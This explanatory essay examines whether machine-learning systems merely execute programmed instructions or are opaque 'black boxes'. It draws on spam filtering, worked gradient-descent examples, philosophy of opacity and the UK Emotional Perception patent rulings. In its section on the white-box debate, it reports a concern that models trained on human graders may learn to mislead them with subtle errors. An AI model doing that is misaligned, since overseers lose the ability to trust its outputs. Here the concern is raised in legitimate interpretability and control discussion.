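# Are machine-learning systems black boxes, or do they only execute what people programmed?

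## How a learning system is made, and what is in dispute

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a computer works out how to do a task from examples, whereas older software follows rules that a person wrote for the task. Spam filters, translation services and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude all use it. Some people say these systems only carry out what somebody programmed into them, like any other software. Others say they are "black boxes", and that nobody, including their makers, knows why they do what they do. These claims are usually presented as opposites, but the first is about where behaviour comes from and the second is about who can understand it, so both could easily be true of the same system. Judging either claim requires knowing roughly how these systems are made.

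### A written rule and a learned one

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes one programmer's attempts to filter email, first with hand-written rules and then with a program that learned from examples. Graham spent about six months on the rules, writing software that looked for telltale features of spam. The crudest rule, a single line of code, blocked any message containing the word "click". Graham chose that word and can explain why. The rule caught 79.7% of the spam in his own collection, with 1.2% false positives (innocent messages blocked by mistake). The last few percent of spam proved much harder to catch, and as Graham made the rules stricter, they blocked more innocent mail.

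So Graham stopped listing features himself and wrote a second program that finds them in the mail. It starts from two piles of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. It counts how often each word occurs in each pile and turns the counts into a probability that a message containing the word is spam. For each new message, it picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5, combines those probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for weighing evidence), and treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9. The word "sex" came out at 0.97 and "sexy" at 0.99, so a message containing both, with no other evidence, scores 99.97%. On Graham's mail the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked nothing legitimate. Nobody had entered "ff0000", the web code for bright red, as a warning sign, but it turned out to be one of the program's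 best indicators of spam, as good as any pornographic term.

Graham also made many of the choices in the second program. He decided what counts as a word, chose to use fifteen words and a threshold of 0.9, and assigned 0.4 to any word the filter had not seen before. He found by trial and error that doubling the counts from the legitimate pile helped keep legitimate mail from being marked as spam. Graham chose the method and made it cautious, but the score for bright red came from spammers' use of it in their emails.

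### What people choose and what training produces

Most of today's systems are neural networks, which are far more elaborate than a table of word counts but are made in much the same way. People write or choose an architecture, some data, an objective and a training procedure. Training then produces the weights, the numbers that determine what the system does with an input. An architecture together with its weights is called a model.

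Before ruling on a neural network in the patent case *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited* (2024), the Court of Appeal explained how such networks work, in terms it did not expect either side to contest. An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with another adjustable number, and puts the total through a fixed function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. The architecture determines the number of neurons and layers and how they are connected, but not the values of the weights.

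The data are the examples. In the court's illustration, they are pictures of flowers, dogs and other things, each labelled with the answer the network should give. The objective is the score that training is meant to improve. When a lower score is better, practitioners call it a loss function, and here it measures the gap between the network's output and the label. The training procedure changes the weights a little, checks the loss, and changes them again. Some kinds of learning do not use labels, and reinforcement learning uses a reward for good results, but somebody still has to choose what the procedure will work on and what it will improve.

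Developers also hold back some examples from training and use them to test generalisation, which is how the network handles new inputs. Generalisation is the reason for training, since a filter that recognised only the 4,000 spam messages already collected would be useless. It is also central to the dispute about programming, because nobody has supplied the answer for a new input.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this process with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. Engineers don't code the edge detectors, which form during training because weights that respond to edges lower the loss.

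### One weight, worked in full

The smallest possible learning system has a single weight. Let the model be y = w × x, where x is the input, y the output and w the weight. The only training example has input 2 and label 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and w starts at 1.

With w at 1 the model outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The procedure now needs to know which way to move w. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss changes as w increases: 2 × 2 × (2w − 6), which at w = 1 comes to −16. The minus sign means that a larger w would bring the loss down. The procedure multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w. Since 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6, the new weight is 2.6. Repeating the calculation gives:

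| Steps taken | w | Output for x = 2 | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001024 | −0.128 |

Each step removes four fifths of the remaining distance, so w approaches 3. This method is called gradient descent. *Linear regression*, a lesson in Google's online course, describes the same loop, which calculates the loss, finds the direction that reduces it, moves the weights a small amount in that direction, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

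Someone who holds that computers only do what people program has a strong case that people put the 3 there, because everything the procedure did was arithmetic that somebody specified in advance. A person chose the pair 2 and 6 and the form y = w × x, and 3 is the only weight that fits that pair exactly. If the model had been y = x + b, the same example would have led to b = 4, and for the input 5 the trained model would output 9 instead of 15. The step size matters too. At 0.25, the weight would jump back and forth between 1 and 5 forever.

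The other side can point out that the code contains no 3. If the label is 8 instead of 6, the same code arrives at 4. The programmer did not need to know the answer, or even what the numbers stood for. If we say that a person programmed the 3, we are counting everything that follows from what a person supplied as programmed, whether or not anyone knew it would follow. The word can be used that way, but then it no longer implies that anybody intended or foresaw the result, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether a machine's behaviour was programmed.

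In so small a case little hangs on the disagreement, because anyone can divide 6 by 2 and see the answer before training begins.

### From one weight to billions

A model with only two adjustable numbers, a weight and a constant, is still easy to understand. Google's lesson fits one to made-up data on cars and gets a weight of −5.44 and a constant of 35.94, so each extra thousand pounds of car lowers the predicted miles per gallon by 5.44. For models this simple, the loss is bowl-shaped, so the training procedure is bound to find the single lowest point. Large networks have no such guarantee, and training one can end in many different sets of weights, depending partly on the random numbers it started with.

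Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions or even trillions of weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, so they start from random ones and set the model a simple objective, which is to predict the next word in a piece of text. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. The process is the same as the one-weight loop, except that each example now changes a vast number of weights at once, and each weight's final value depends on a vast number of examples. As a result, a given behaviour can rarely be traced to just a few examples.

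The code that people write by hand does not have to grow with the network. Karpathy's *microgpt* fits a complete small language model into 200 lines, including the network, the training loop and the code that generates text, and he remarks that "everything else is just efficiency." Efficiency matters a great deal for commercial systems, because the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. But a reader could memorise all 200 lines of *microgpt* and still not know what the trained network will write.

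Bengio and colleagues describe several stages at which developers intervene. Before training, developers filter the data to remove harmful content and duplicates, among other things. After the first stage of training, they train the model further on selected examples or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. Then they build a product around the model, which may include a separate filter that blocks certain requests or answers. When a chatbot declines to answer, the cause may therefore lie in its weights or in a component that someone added around the model, and the user often cannot tell which.

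After training, the weights usually stay frozen while the system is in use. A computer takes the input, multiplies and adds layer by layer, and delivers an output. The Court of Appeal noted that the weights of a trained network can be copied into another with the same layout, which then performs the task without being trained itself. At this stage a network looks much like ordinary software. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court overturned the lower court's decision but still held that a neural network is a "program for a computer". Developers still fine-tune many models after release, so the weights behind a product may change from one month to the next.

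### Two questions in one dispute

Many people believe that programmers write the rules AI systems follow. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 33% answered that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and another 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 39% chose the correct answer, that the systems had processed huge amounts of text. The 33% are mistaken about language models, but their mistake does not refute a more careful, long-standing claim in computing, that a machine's output never goes beyond the combined code and data people put into it.

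Some of the people who build the systems take the opposite view. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that a character in a video game says a line because a human programmed it to, and that generative AI "is not like that at all." When such a system summarises a financial document, he writes, its makers have no idea, at a precise level, why it picks one word over another. He says developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside emerge from these.

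Amodei moves within a few sentences from who or what produced a behaviour to who can explain how it works. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, because people understand some programmed behaviour but not all of it, and the same is true of learned behaviour.

A person wrote the rule that blocks "click", and it is easy to understand. The one-weight model got its 3 from training, and anyone who can multiply can understand it completely. A large language model also got its behaviour from training, but it is much harder to understand. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can read every weight and record how every component responds to a prompt, but they still cannot use those numbers to explain the model's behaviour, or even to predict well how it will respond to the next prompt.

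People can write a program without understanding its behaviour. A mild case is a spam filter whose developer assigns points to each suspicious word and blocks any message above a certain total. Graham complained that nobody knows what such scores mean, including the developer. One can follow the addition and still be unable to say how likely a message with seven points is to be spam. Cellular automata are a stronger example. Amodei lists them, along with snowflakes and economies, among things we understand in principle but not in detail. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a short written rule about their neighbours. The author knows the rule perfectly, but for some rules the only known way to find out what the grid will look like after a thousand steps is to run all thousand. Whether that counts as failing to understand it depends on what one wanted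 to know, and people use "black box" for several such failures of understanding.

People mix up the two questions partly because a line of hand-written code generally had a purpose that its programmer could explain, while no programmer wrote a model's weights. The researcher Naomi Saphra argues in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025) that without understanding a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works." Some structures in a language model that look important may be leftovers from an earlier phase of training that no longer do anything, much as an animal may carry the remnant of an organ. If Saphra is right, understanding a model partly depends on knowing its training history. But someone could have a complete record of how a network was made, including every line of code and every document in the data, and be no closer to explaining how it picks its next word.

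Who is to blame for a model's error depends heavily on where the error came from. If a clerk enters 8 instead of 6 as the label in the one-weight example, the trained model is wrong for every input except zero, and the error can be traced to the clerk. A language model's error can seldom be traced to a single entry, and each account of its origin suits somebody. People who say the model only does what it was programmed to do are blaming the developer, while those who say it learned the behavior by itself are blaming nobody in particular. Blame also depends on understanding, since we usually hold people responsible for what they could have foreseen. But a company that cannot explain its system can still be held responsible for deciding to release it.

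Trust depends more on understanding a system than on knowing its origin. One can trust a system on its record, as Graham trusted a filter that had blocked no legitimate mail, but a record covers only the kinds of input the system has already received. Amodei observes that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that opacity can rule it out altogether in mortgage assessments, where the law requires decisions to be explainable. Beliefs about origin also affect trust, and many people are misinformed. In the survey, 45% thought that a chatbot answers by looking up the exact answer in a database, as did 44% of regular users. Mishra suspects that people who believe this trust a chatbot's answers too readily, because they take a generated sentence for a fact that somebody has checked.

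## What the phrase "black box" means

Engineers call a system a black box when they describe it only by its inputs and outputs. The phrase spread from radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War, where amplifiers, filters and receivers sat in black-speckled cases. The philosopher Mario Bunge set out a general theory of such descriptions in 1963. On Bunge's account, the structure of the box is irrelevant, whether or not anybody knows it.

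A description of only a program's inputs and outputs leaves a good deal out. Suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n × (n + 1) / 2. Both return 5,050 for 100, and they agree on every other positive whole number. But for −3, the first program has nothing to add and returns 0, while the second returns 3. Someone who had seen only the results for positive inputs could not have predicted this difference.

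Programmers still use the phrase in this sense. In black-box testing, a tester runs a program without reading its code, even when the code is available. A Eurozine essay on the history of opaque software compares this to test-driving a used car instead of inspecting every part. The essay also points out that for large, complicated programs, this method finds more mistakes in a given time than logical checking does.

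The phrase became a complaint as people began applying it to systems they wanted to understand and couldn't. In 1964 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem used it for future machines whose structure nobody would understand. In 2008 the New York Times reported that a program for recommending films, written for a contest run by Netflix, had become a black box to its own developers. One of them, Chris Volinsky, later told the Eurozine essayist that this description was fair, because the final version combined more than 800 models. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) credits a 2015 book by Frank Pasquale with making the phrase popular as a criticism of algorithms. The criticism has since reached lawmakers. A US Senate policy document, which Ball quotes in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, warns that opaque AI may be unacceptable where the law requires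 a clear understanding of how a system operates.

The phrase "black box" can now mean that someone chose not to look inside a system, that someone looked and could make no sense of it, or that the owner won't let anybody look.

### Opaque to whom, and when

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026) summarise in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* as secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. A bank is being secretive if it could find out why its system refused a customer a credit card but says only that "the system has decided". Graham published exactly how his spam filter works, and a programmer can follow the account easily, but a reader without the training to know Bayes' rule will probably get lost. Volinsky's 800 models weren't secret, and the team that built them had the training to understand them, but there were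 too many to take in, a problem that publishing a system's code doesn't solve.

Philosophers usually start from Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, which Müller (2025) quotes in *Deep opacity in AI*. A process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, meaning roughly everything that bears on whether its result is right. Calling a system opaque is therefore incomplete without saying to whom and when. For example, Scotland's largest telescope, in St Andrews, is more than fifty years old, and people have modified it repeatedly without keeping the records in one place. According to Eurozine, it depends heavily on one retired computer scientist who has worked out its layers of old technology. If he forgot what he knows, the telescope would become more opaque to him even though no part of it had changed.

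The word "all" makes this definition too broad. A computer that adds a billion numbers takes about a billion steps, which nobody will ever check, so the sum counts as opaque even though nothing about it is puzzling. Durán and Formanek, whom Müller also quotes, narrow the definition to the steps that justify the result. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) also discusses Humphreys's idea of essential opacity, where human nature makes it impossible for a person to know all the relevant elements. Müller similarly uses "deep opacity" for systems that even experts making their best efforts could never understand.

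There is plenty of evidence that researchers cannot yet explain most of what large language models do. People who say that "nobody knows" how a model works often go on to say that nobody ever could. That is a much bigger claim, and the shortage of explanations so far is weak evidence for it.

### How a network learned, and what it learned

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge also distinguished between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. Ratti describes a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by relying on non-medical information accidentally left in the images. Until someone notices, its users do not know what it has learned. Once they notice, they know something important about what it has learned, but they may still be unable to explain how training led it to rely on that information instead of the features of a tumour.

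In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that engineers can write a training procedure and still not understand how the weights change during training. They call this lack of understanding "learning opacity". Engineers may have the code, the data and every setting, which together describe the process completely and exactly, and still be unable to predict even roughly how it will go.

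Stein and Raidl blame three properties of training: it is sensitive to the starting weights, it involves feedback, and it is sensitive to the data. We can show the first two by splitting the weight in the one-weight model in two, so that y = a × b × x, and keeping the same training example, with input 2 and label 6. The loss is now (2ab − 6)², and any pair of weights whose product is 3 fits perfectly, so the pair that training reaches depends on the starting weights. The slope is 4b(2ab − 6) for a and 4a(2ab − 6) for b, so each weight's next step depends on the current value of the other. This feedback connects all the weights in a large network.

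The starting values now also affect the result, even when the code and data are the same. With small steps, a and b both end up near 1.73 if they both start at 1, and near −1.73 if they both start at −1. If they both start at 0, both slopes are 0, so neither value ever changes.

Real networks can be just as sensitive. Stein and Raidl cite 2015 experiments by He and colleagues in which training failed to reach a solution when the network's starting weights came from one bell curve, but succeeded when they came from another that differed in a single parameter. In earlier experiments by Glorot and Bengio, the choice of starting weights alone changed the error on new examples by up to 12%. One reason is that some artificial neurons start in a range where their output hardly responds to their input. The slopes for their weights are then close to zero, so training barely changes those weights.

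Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible, since a method without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. Their argument is about predicting the course of training, and it doesn't rule out examining the finished model or managing a process that people can't predict. The experiments on starting weights also produced recipes for choosing them, which engineers now use widely, though Stein and Raidl say the choice is still often a guess.

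### Complaints that are not about opacity

Few people know how a pocket calculator works, but hardly anyone objects to it as a black box, because it gives the answers they expect. Learning systems often bother people because their answers are surprising. But people use these systems partly to find things they didn't expect. A hospital that uses a network to look for warning signs in patients' data hopes to find ones its doctors have missed, so it can't also demand that the network never produce anything unexpected.

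Unfamiliarity is another source of unease. People explain a judge's sentencing decision as they explain anyone's behaviour, by what the judge believed and wanted. The decision therefore seems transparent, even though they know nothing about what happened in the judge's brain. They find it harder to explain a network's output this way and believe the explanation.

Müller points out that someone who asks why a bank turned down an application usually wants more than a list of causes. The applicant wants a justification, a reason that would make the refusal fair. A printout of every multiplication inside the bank's model would remove the opacity for a reader patient enough to work through it, but the applicant would have just as much to complain about. If the bank's rule discriminates against foreigners, understanding it fully strengthens the case against it.

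### The argument that networks are white boxes

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that neural networks are white boxes, the opposite of black boxes. They reserved "black box" for the human brain. Developers can read every weight in a network and change any of them at almost no cost. Parents and teachers have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes rebel by doing the opposite of what they are told. Developers can also reset a network to an earlier state and repeat an experiment exactly, which no psychologist can do with a person.

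Much of the argument relies on gradient descent, which works on billions of weights just as it did on one. Someone who wants a network to behave differently can use a computer to calculate a useful change to every weight without knowing what any weight does. Pope and Belrose thought this would keep AI much more controllable than people are, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

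Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is far more pessimistic about that risk and objects to the label. Suppose a language model reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt, and someone asks why it doesn't answer "banana". Byrnes thinks a satisfying answer might take decades of work. By contrast, if a type of aeroplane tended to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably find out why quite quickly, and the maintainers of the Linux operating system could often explain an odd behaviour within minutes. Another reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, describes a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what is going on in them, but still counts access to the weights as a reason for hope.

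The estimate of "decades" was a guess, and a commenter on Byrnes's post expected good tools for such questions in less than ten years. Researchers have since explained some behaviours of some models. But the basic objection doesn't depend on the number of years. In 1961 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used "white box" for a system that somebody builds to a known structural plan, which describes a network's architecture but not its weights.

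Byrnes readily accepts that developers can inspect and adjust a network in ways that are impossible even with a mouse's brain, and suggests that everybody stop saying "black box" and "white box" and say what they mean instead. In a reply to Byrnes, Belrose defends the original argument by saying that people can directly adjust an AI's circuitry, cut its reasoning short or return it to a previous state. These are ways of steering a system, and they don't require being able to explain it, which is what Byrnes's "apple" example is about.

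Whether it is enough to steer a model without being able to explain it depends on the measure used to steer it. Sam Marks, who also commented on the post, agreed that access to the weights is a real advantage that we don't have with humans. But he worried that a system trained to produce answers that look good to human graders may learn to mislead them, for example by introducing subtle errors they won't catch. Gradient descent raises the score even where the score is flawed, and full access to the weights makes it more effective at this. Unless engineers understand the weights well enough to see that a model has learned to please its graders, they have to catch it in the model's behaviour.

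I think the white-box argument therefore succeeds as a point about access and fails as a point about knowledge.

 

The 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes much the same position. It reports that developers almost never understand the mechanisms their systems have learned, but that they have more access to and control over those systems than is possible with biological minds.

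Confusing the two has had political consequences. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US and British governments that the black-box problem had been solved. John Carmack, a programmer who signed the statement, later called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It.

### Programs that baffled their own programmers

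Byrnes's comparison with Linux assumes that people understand ordinary software. Computer scientists doubted this long before language models existed. In 1987 Joseph Weizenbaum told the German magazine LOG IN that no one person could fully understand any large system. His example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy being developed by researchers in Berlin. It had about ten thousand lines of code, a fifth as many as the average iPhone app in 2013. That same year Der Spiegel published a conversation between Weizenbaum and another computer scientist, Klaus Haefner. The moderator, Michael Haller, remarked that even the people who had programmed complex operations often couldn't understand them, and then fell back on the "black box" model. Haefner agreed and called such computers dangerous.

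In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum explained how this happens. Teams write large programs over many years, and by the time a program comes into use, most of the original programmers have left and taken their knowledge of it with them. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, had already responded in 1967 to the claim that a program only does what its programmer told it to do: "There isn't any one programmer." According to Eurozine, even the simplest program relies on borrowed code longer than the program itself.

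The Eurozine essayist finds almost all of today's complaints about machine learning in Weizenbaum's 1976 chapter. Amodei, however, calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in a passage quoted in *The Black Box Myth* (Tech Policy Press). Weizenbaum's examples show that there is a precedent for relying on systems that no individual understood.

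But a newcomer with good notes and enough time could have recovered the reason for each line of Globus, whereas better notes would not help with a network's weights, which no programmer wrote. This difficulty predates the 2020s. In 1960, Wiener was writing about draughts programs that learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

Weizenbaum feared that programs nobody understood would become impossible to change, since any substantial alteration might break them. Developers can still change networks they don't understand, and regularly do so by retraining them, though they may also change other behaviours without noticing.

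The opacity of a model built from physics can be more worrying than that of a learned one. Doboszewski and Elder studied the methods astronomers use to produce images of black holes. They were most troubled by the opacity of simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. These simulations are built from physics, yet researchers do not fully understand why they succeed or fail. Doboszewski and Elder were less worried about using machine learning to make the images, as long as other methods provide independent checks on the results.

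### Four cases

Calling a system a black box can mean that people can't see its inner workings, that they can see them but can't understand them, that they can't predict what the system will do, or that they can't change it. Systems called black boxes differ a good deal in which of these are true.

| System | Access | Comprehension | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old payroll program without its source code | Machine code only | Slow and partial | Good in routine cases | Poor |
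| Secret but simple scoring formula | Owner only | Easy once seen | Perfect for the owner, rough for others | Owner only |
| Language model with public weights | Complete for the weights | Slight | Exact by running it, otherwise weak | Strong, with side effects |
| Human official | None to the brain | Through stated reasons | Fair | Through rules and appeals |

A company that has lost the source code of its payroll program still has the machine code, the instructions the computer carries out. It lacks the names and comments that helped readers understand what the instructions were for. An engineer can slowly work out some of this. After twenty years of payslips, the staff know what the program does in an ordinary month, but not what it will do with a new kind of contract. This case best fits Weizenbaum's fear about programs that nobody dares to change.

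The secret formula is a different kind of black box. Suppose a lender adds two points for each missed payment, subtracts one for each year at the same address, and refuses anyone with more than five points. This rule is easy to apply, and it is opaque to applicants only because the lender keeps it secret. *Institutional black boxes pose an even greater risk than algorithmic ones*, a paper about AI in law, distinguishes rules that no human can interpret from rules that somebody keeps secret, and argues that secrecy is the greater danger. The lender could end the opacity by publishing the formula. Outsiders can also sometimes learn enough about a secret rule to act on it. Longo and Kudina mention ride-hailing drivers who worked out how to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

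Anyone can download the weights of a public language model, but how they work is not understood in much detail. If the random choices are fixed, running a second copy of the model shows exactly how the first will answer a prompt. This doesn't explain the answer, and it doesn't help with prompts that nobody has thought to try. Control over the model is also divided, because users can retrain their own copies and the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

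If access is what matters, the human official is the most opaque of the four. Officials can give reasons for their decisions, but the Eurozine essay points out that people are only dimly aware of many of the influences on them, so those reasons may not be the real causes. The essay argues that we shouldn't hold software to stricter standards than other things we use without fully understanding them, such as general anaesthetics. Müller cites a related charge from Zerilli and colleagues that critics of AI apply a double standard.

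This charge has some merit, but the cases are not quite alike. People have long experience of how officials go wrong and have built appeals and inspections around it, but they have much less experience with networks. An official's bad habits also affect only the cases that official handles, while a model used by every office will make the same mistake in all of them. The people affected often can't go elsewhere. As Eurozine notes, prisoners cannot choose which software estimates their likelihood of reoffending.

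### The people around the box

The lender's formula is opaque because a person decided to keep it secret, and the payroll program is opaque partly because a company failed to look after its source code. Both causes lie outside the systems themselves. Longo and Kudina argue that the black box metaphor generally draws attention away from such causes. It presents an algorithm as a sealed object that acts on people from outside, which encourages people to search for hidden values in the code and ignore the people and institutions that built the algorithm and put it to use. They compare this to an example by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor is shown the libraries and colleges of Oxford and then asks to see the university. Someone could read all the code of a system that scores benefit claims and still not know who decided to use it or whether claimants can appeal.

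This criticism is limited, because we can know who bought a medical network, and why, without knowing whether it is detecting tumours or stray marks on the images. To find out, somebody has to test the network or examine its workings.

Tech Policy Press accepts that the inner workings of connected neurons are a real black box, but it objects when companies apply the label to things that people do understand. For instance, these models are well known to respond to text by generating similar text, which broadly explains why a chatbot produces unethical text after a prompt that suggests it.

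The metaphor sometimes hides actual workers. Panoptykon's *Black-Boxed Politics* recalls that in 2019 users of Amazon's Alexa, Google's Assistant and Apple's Siri were shocked to learn that people, many of them poorly paid and overseas, were reviewing recordings of private conversations. Most customers had thought the assistants were fully automated, and reading every weight in the speech-recognition models would not have revealed the workers to them.

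## Whether a trained network is a program, and who wrote it

Calling a machine "programmed" can mean that it follows instructions or that a person wrote those instructions. For most of the history of computing, people had little reason to separate the two meanings, because programmers wrote the instructions in a payroll system or a word processor. Graham's rule against "click" fits both meanings. His second filter also followed instructions, including one he didn't write, which was in effect to count "ff0000" heavily against any message containing it.

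People who argue about whether AI "only does what it was programmed to do" often prove one of these things and then claim the other. In a long dispute over a British patent, a patent official and three courts had to decide which meaning counted.

### Grown or built

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, likes to say that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei, who quotes the remark, compares making them to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows, but nobody can predict its exact shape. Developers' choices likewise shape the mechanisms inside a model only loosely.

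The remark means that nobody designed those mechanisms. It is compatible with a computer carrying out every step and with people's choices shaping the result, and the words "more than" allow for some building. Engineers are responsible for far more of a network's training than any gardener is for a plant's growth. A seed contains genes that no gardener wrote and grows by processes the gardener needn't know about, whereas a network usually starts with random weights, and engineers wrote the procedure that changes them. The comparison with a plant still encourages some people to read more into the remark, as if a model were a kind of organism with a nature of its own.

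In another respect the comparison is too kind to developers. Someone who plants a tomato seed at least knows to expect tomatoes.

### The music recommender

In April 2019, the company Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a system that recommends music. Existing services mostly relied on people sorting tracks into genres or on other listeners' playlists. The company wanted to find tracks that a listener would feel were similar, regardless of genre, using only the sound.

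The method trains a neural network on pairs of tracks, using two measures of how far apart the tracks in each pair are. For the first measure, a separate language-processing network turns each track's description, such as "happy and exciting" or "sad and relaxing", into a list of numbers. These numbers work like map coordinates, so tracks that people describe in similar ways end up close together. For the second, the network being trained uses measurable properties of the recording, such as tempo, tone, loudness and rhythm, to place each track on a second map. Training adjusts this network's weights until distances on the second map roughly match distances on the first.

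Suppose two tracks are 8 units apart according to their descriptions but only 3 apart on the second map, an error of 5. The training procedure changes the weights to move the tracks apart. If people describe another pair almost identically, the procedure brings that pair closer together. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights. The network can now place a track that nobody has described, and the system recommends the tracks nearest to it.

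People chose the pairs, the measurable properties and the goal of making the two distances match, but they did not specify which combinations of tempo and tone make music sound sad.

British law, following the European Patent Convention, doesn't allow a patent for a computer program "as such", so the company had a commercial reason to argue that its network wasn't a program. Its lawyers argued, in a written submission that the Court of Appeal quotes, that a programmer has to understand a problem and its solution before writing a program, and that nobody understood this solution. They said the scientists might show "enormous insight" in setting up the training, but could not know in advance what patterns the network would pick up, and usually couldn't work them out afterwards either. The company could therefore consistently seek credit for inventing the training method while insisting that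 it had not written what the training produced.

### Four rulings

Phil Thorpe, the Hearing Officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office, refused the patent application in June 2022. The High Court judgment that followed, *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (Mann, 2023), quotes his reasons. Thorpe wrote that "the programmer defines the problem and the training approach" and that the network builds a suitable model within those boundaries. The company's main idea was to compare tracks in pairs and make the distances converge, and Thorpe considered specifying this to be simply programming.

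This is hard to fault as an account of what people contributed, but it leaves unclear which part of the system Thorpe was calling a program. Sir Anthony Mann, the High Court judge, noticed that the program seemed to include both the programmer's specifications and the learning that followed in one paragraph of the decision, only the specifications in the next, and the whole system in a later one.

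After the hearing, Mann asked both sides to say where the computer was and where the program was. The patent office conceded, to its later regret, that a network built as dedicated hardware, a box of electronics with the neurons wired in, would contain no relevant program. Mann supposed this was because such a box doesn't carry out "a series of instructions pre-ordained by a human". He said the same was true of a network running as software on an ordinary computer, since it too "is not implementing code given to it by a human". People might have programmed the untrained layers, but they had not decided how the trained neurons would work together.

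Both sides accepted that the training stage involved a program. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Emotionally Yours* (2023) describes the human contribution as setting the objectives, choosing the learning algorithm and tuning its settings, with no programming after that. Mann treated the training program as a subsidiary part of the invention and allowed the company's appeal.

Mann's ruling depends on the second meaning of "programmed", because it treats the absence of a human author as the absence of a program. Elsewhere in the judgment, Mann even says that one might call the trained weights "instructions". Mann also says that the network itself created the way its neurons operate, which overstates the network's role. In the one-weight example, the model only multiplies. A person wrote the separate code that compares the output with the label and changes the weight. Saying that a network "trained itself"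 leaves out that person's work, although the person didn't write the 3.

In July 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. By then the patent office had changed its argument to say that the weights were the program, and Lord Justice Birss, who gave the judgment, agreed. He defined a program as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something", and the weights met this definition because a different set of weights would make the same machine process information differently. The company wanted the definition to require "if-then" statements written by a human programmer. Birss found no principle that required a human programmer, and held that "How the program came into being is irrelevant." On this view, only the first meaning of "programmed" matters.

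The UK Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 that a neural network is a program, but for different reasons. Birss had defined a computer as a machine that processes information, which the justices thought would also cover a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox. They also rejected the description of a network as a machine, because engineers can run the same network on an ordinary computer or on specialised chips and get the same outputs. The network is therefore abstract, like any other software. The program is the whole network, including the arrangement of its layers and the function each neuron applies, as well as the weights.

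Two professional bodies, the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys and the IP Federation, had argued that weights are just data. On that view, the program in the one-weight model is "multiply the input by w", and 3 is a number the program uses. The program could equally be described as "multiply the input by 3", and the computer would do the same thing. The justices included the weights in the program.

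Whether the weights count as data or as part of the program matters more for the question of who wrote it. If they are data, people wrote the entire program, but it leaves out most of what makes one trained model behave differently from another. Karpathy's 200 lines, for example, are the same before and after training. If the weights are part of the program, the program accounts for the behaviour, but people wrote only a small part of it. In the claim "people wrote the program, and the program explains what the model does", "program" first means the 200 lines and then means the lines plus the weights.

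### Determined and foreseen

An older British case, *Gale*, had described a program as instructions that a computer can follow to manipulate data "in a predictable manner". The UK Supreme Court read "predictable" as meaning that the instructions determine the result, whether or not anyone can foresee it. Computers are useful largely because they produce results that people couldn't have worked out. A reading that required people to foresee the result might have helped the company, because neural networks are notoriously hard to predict.

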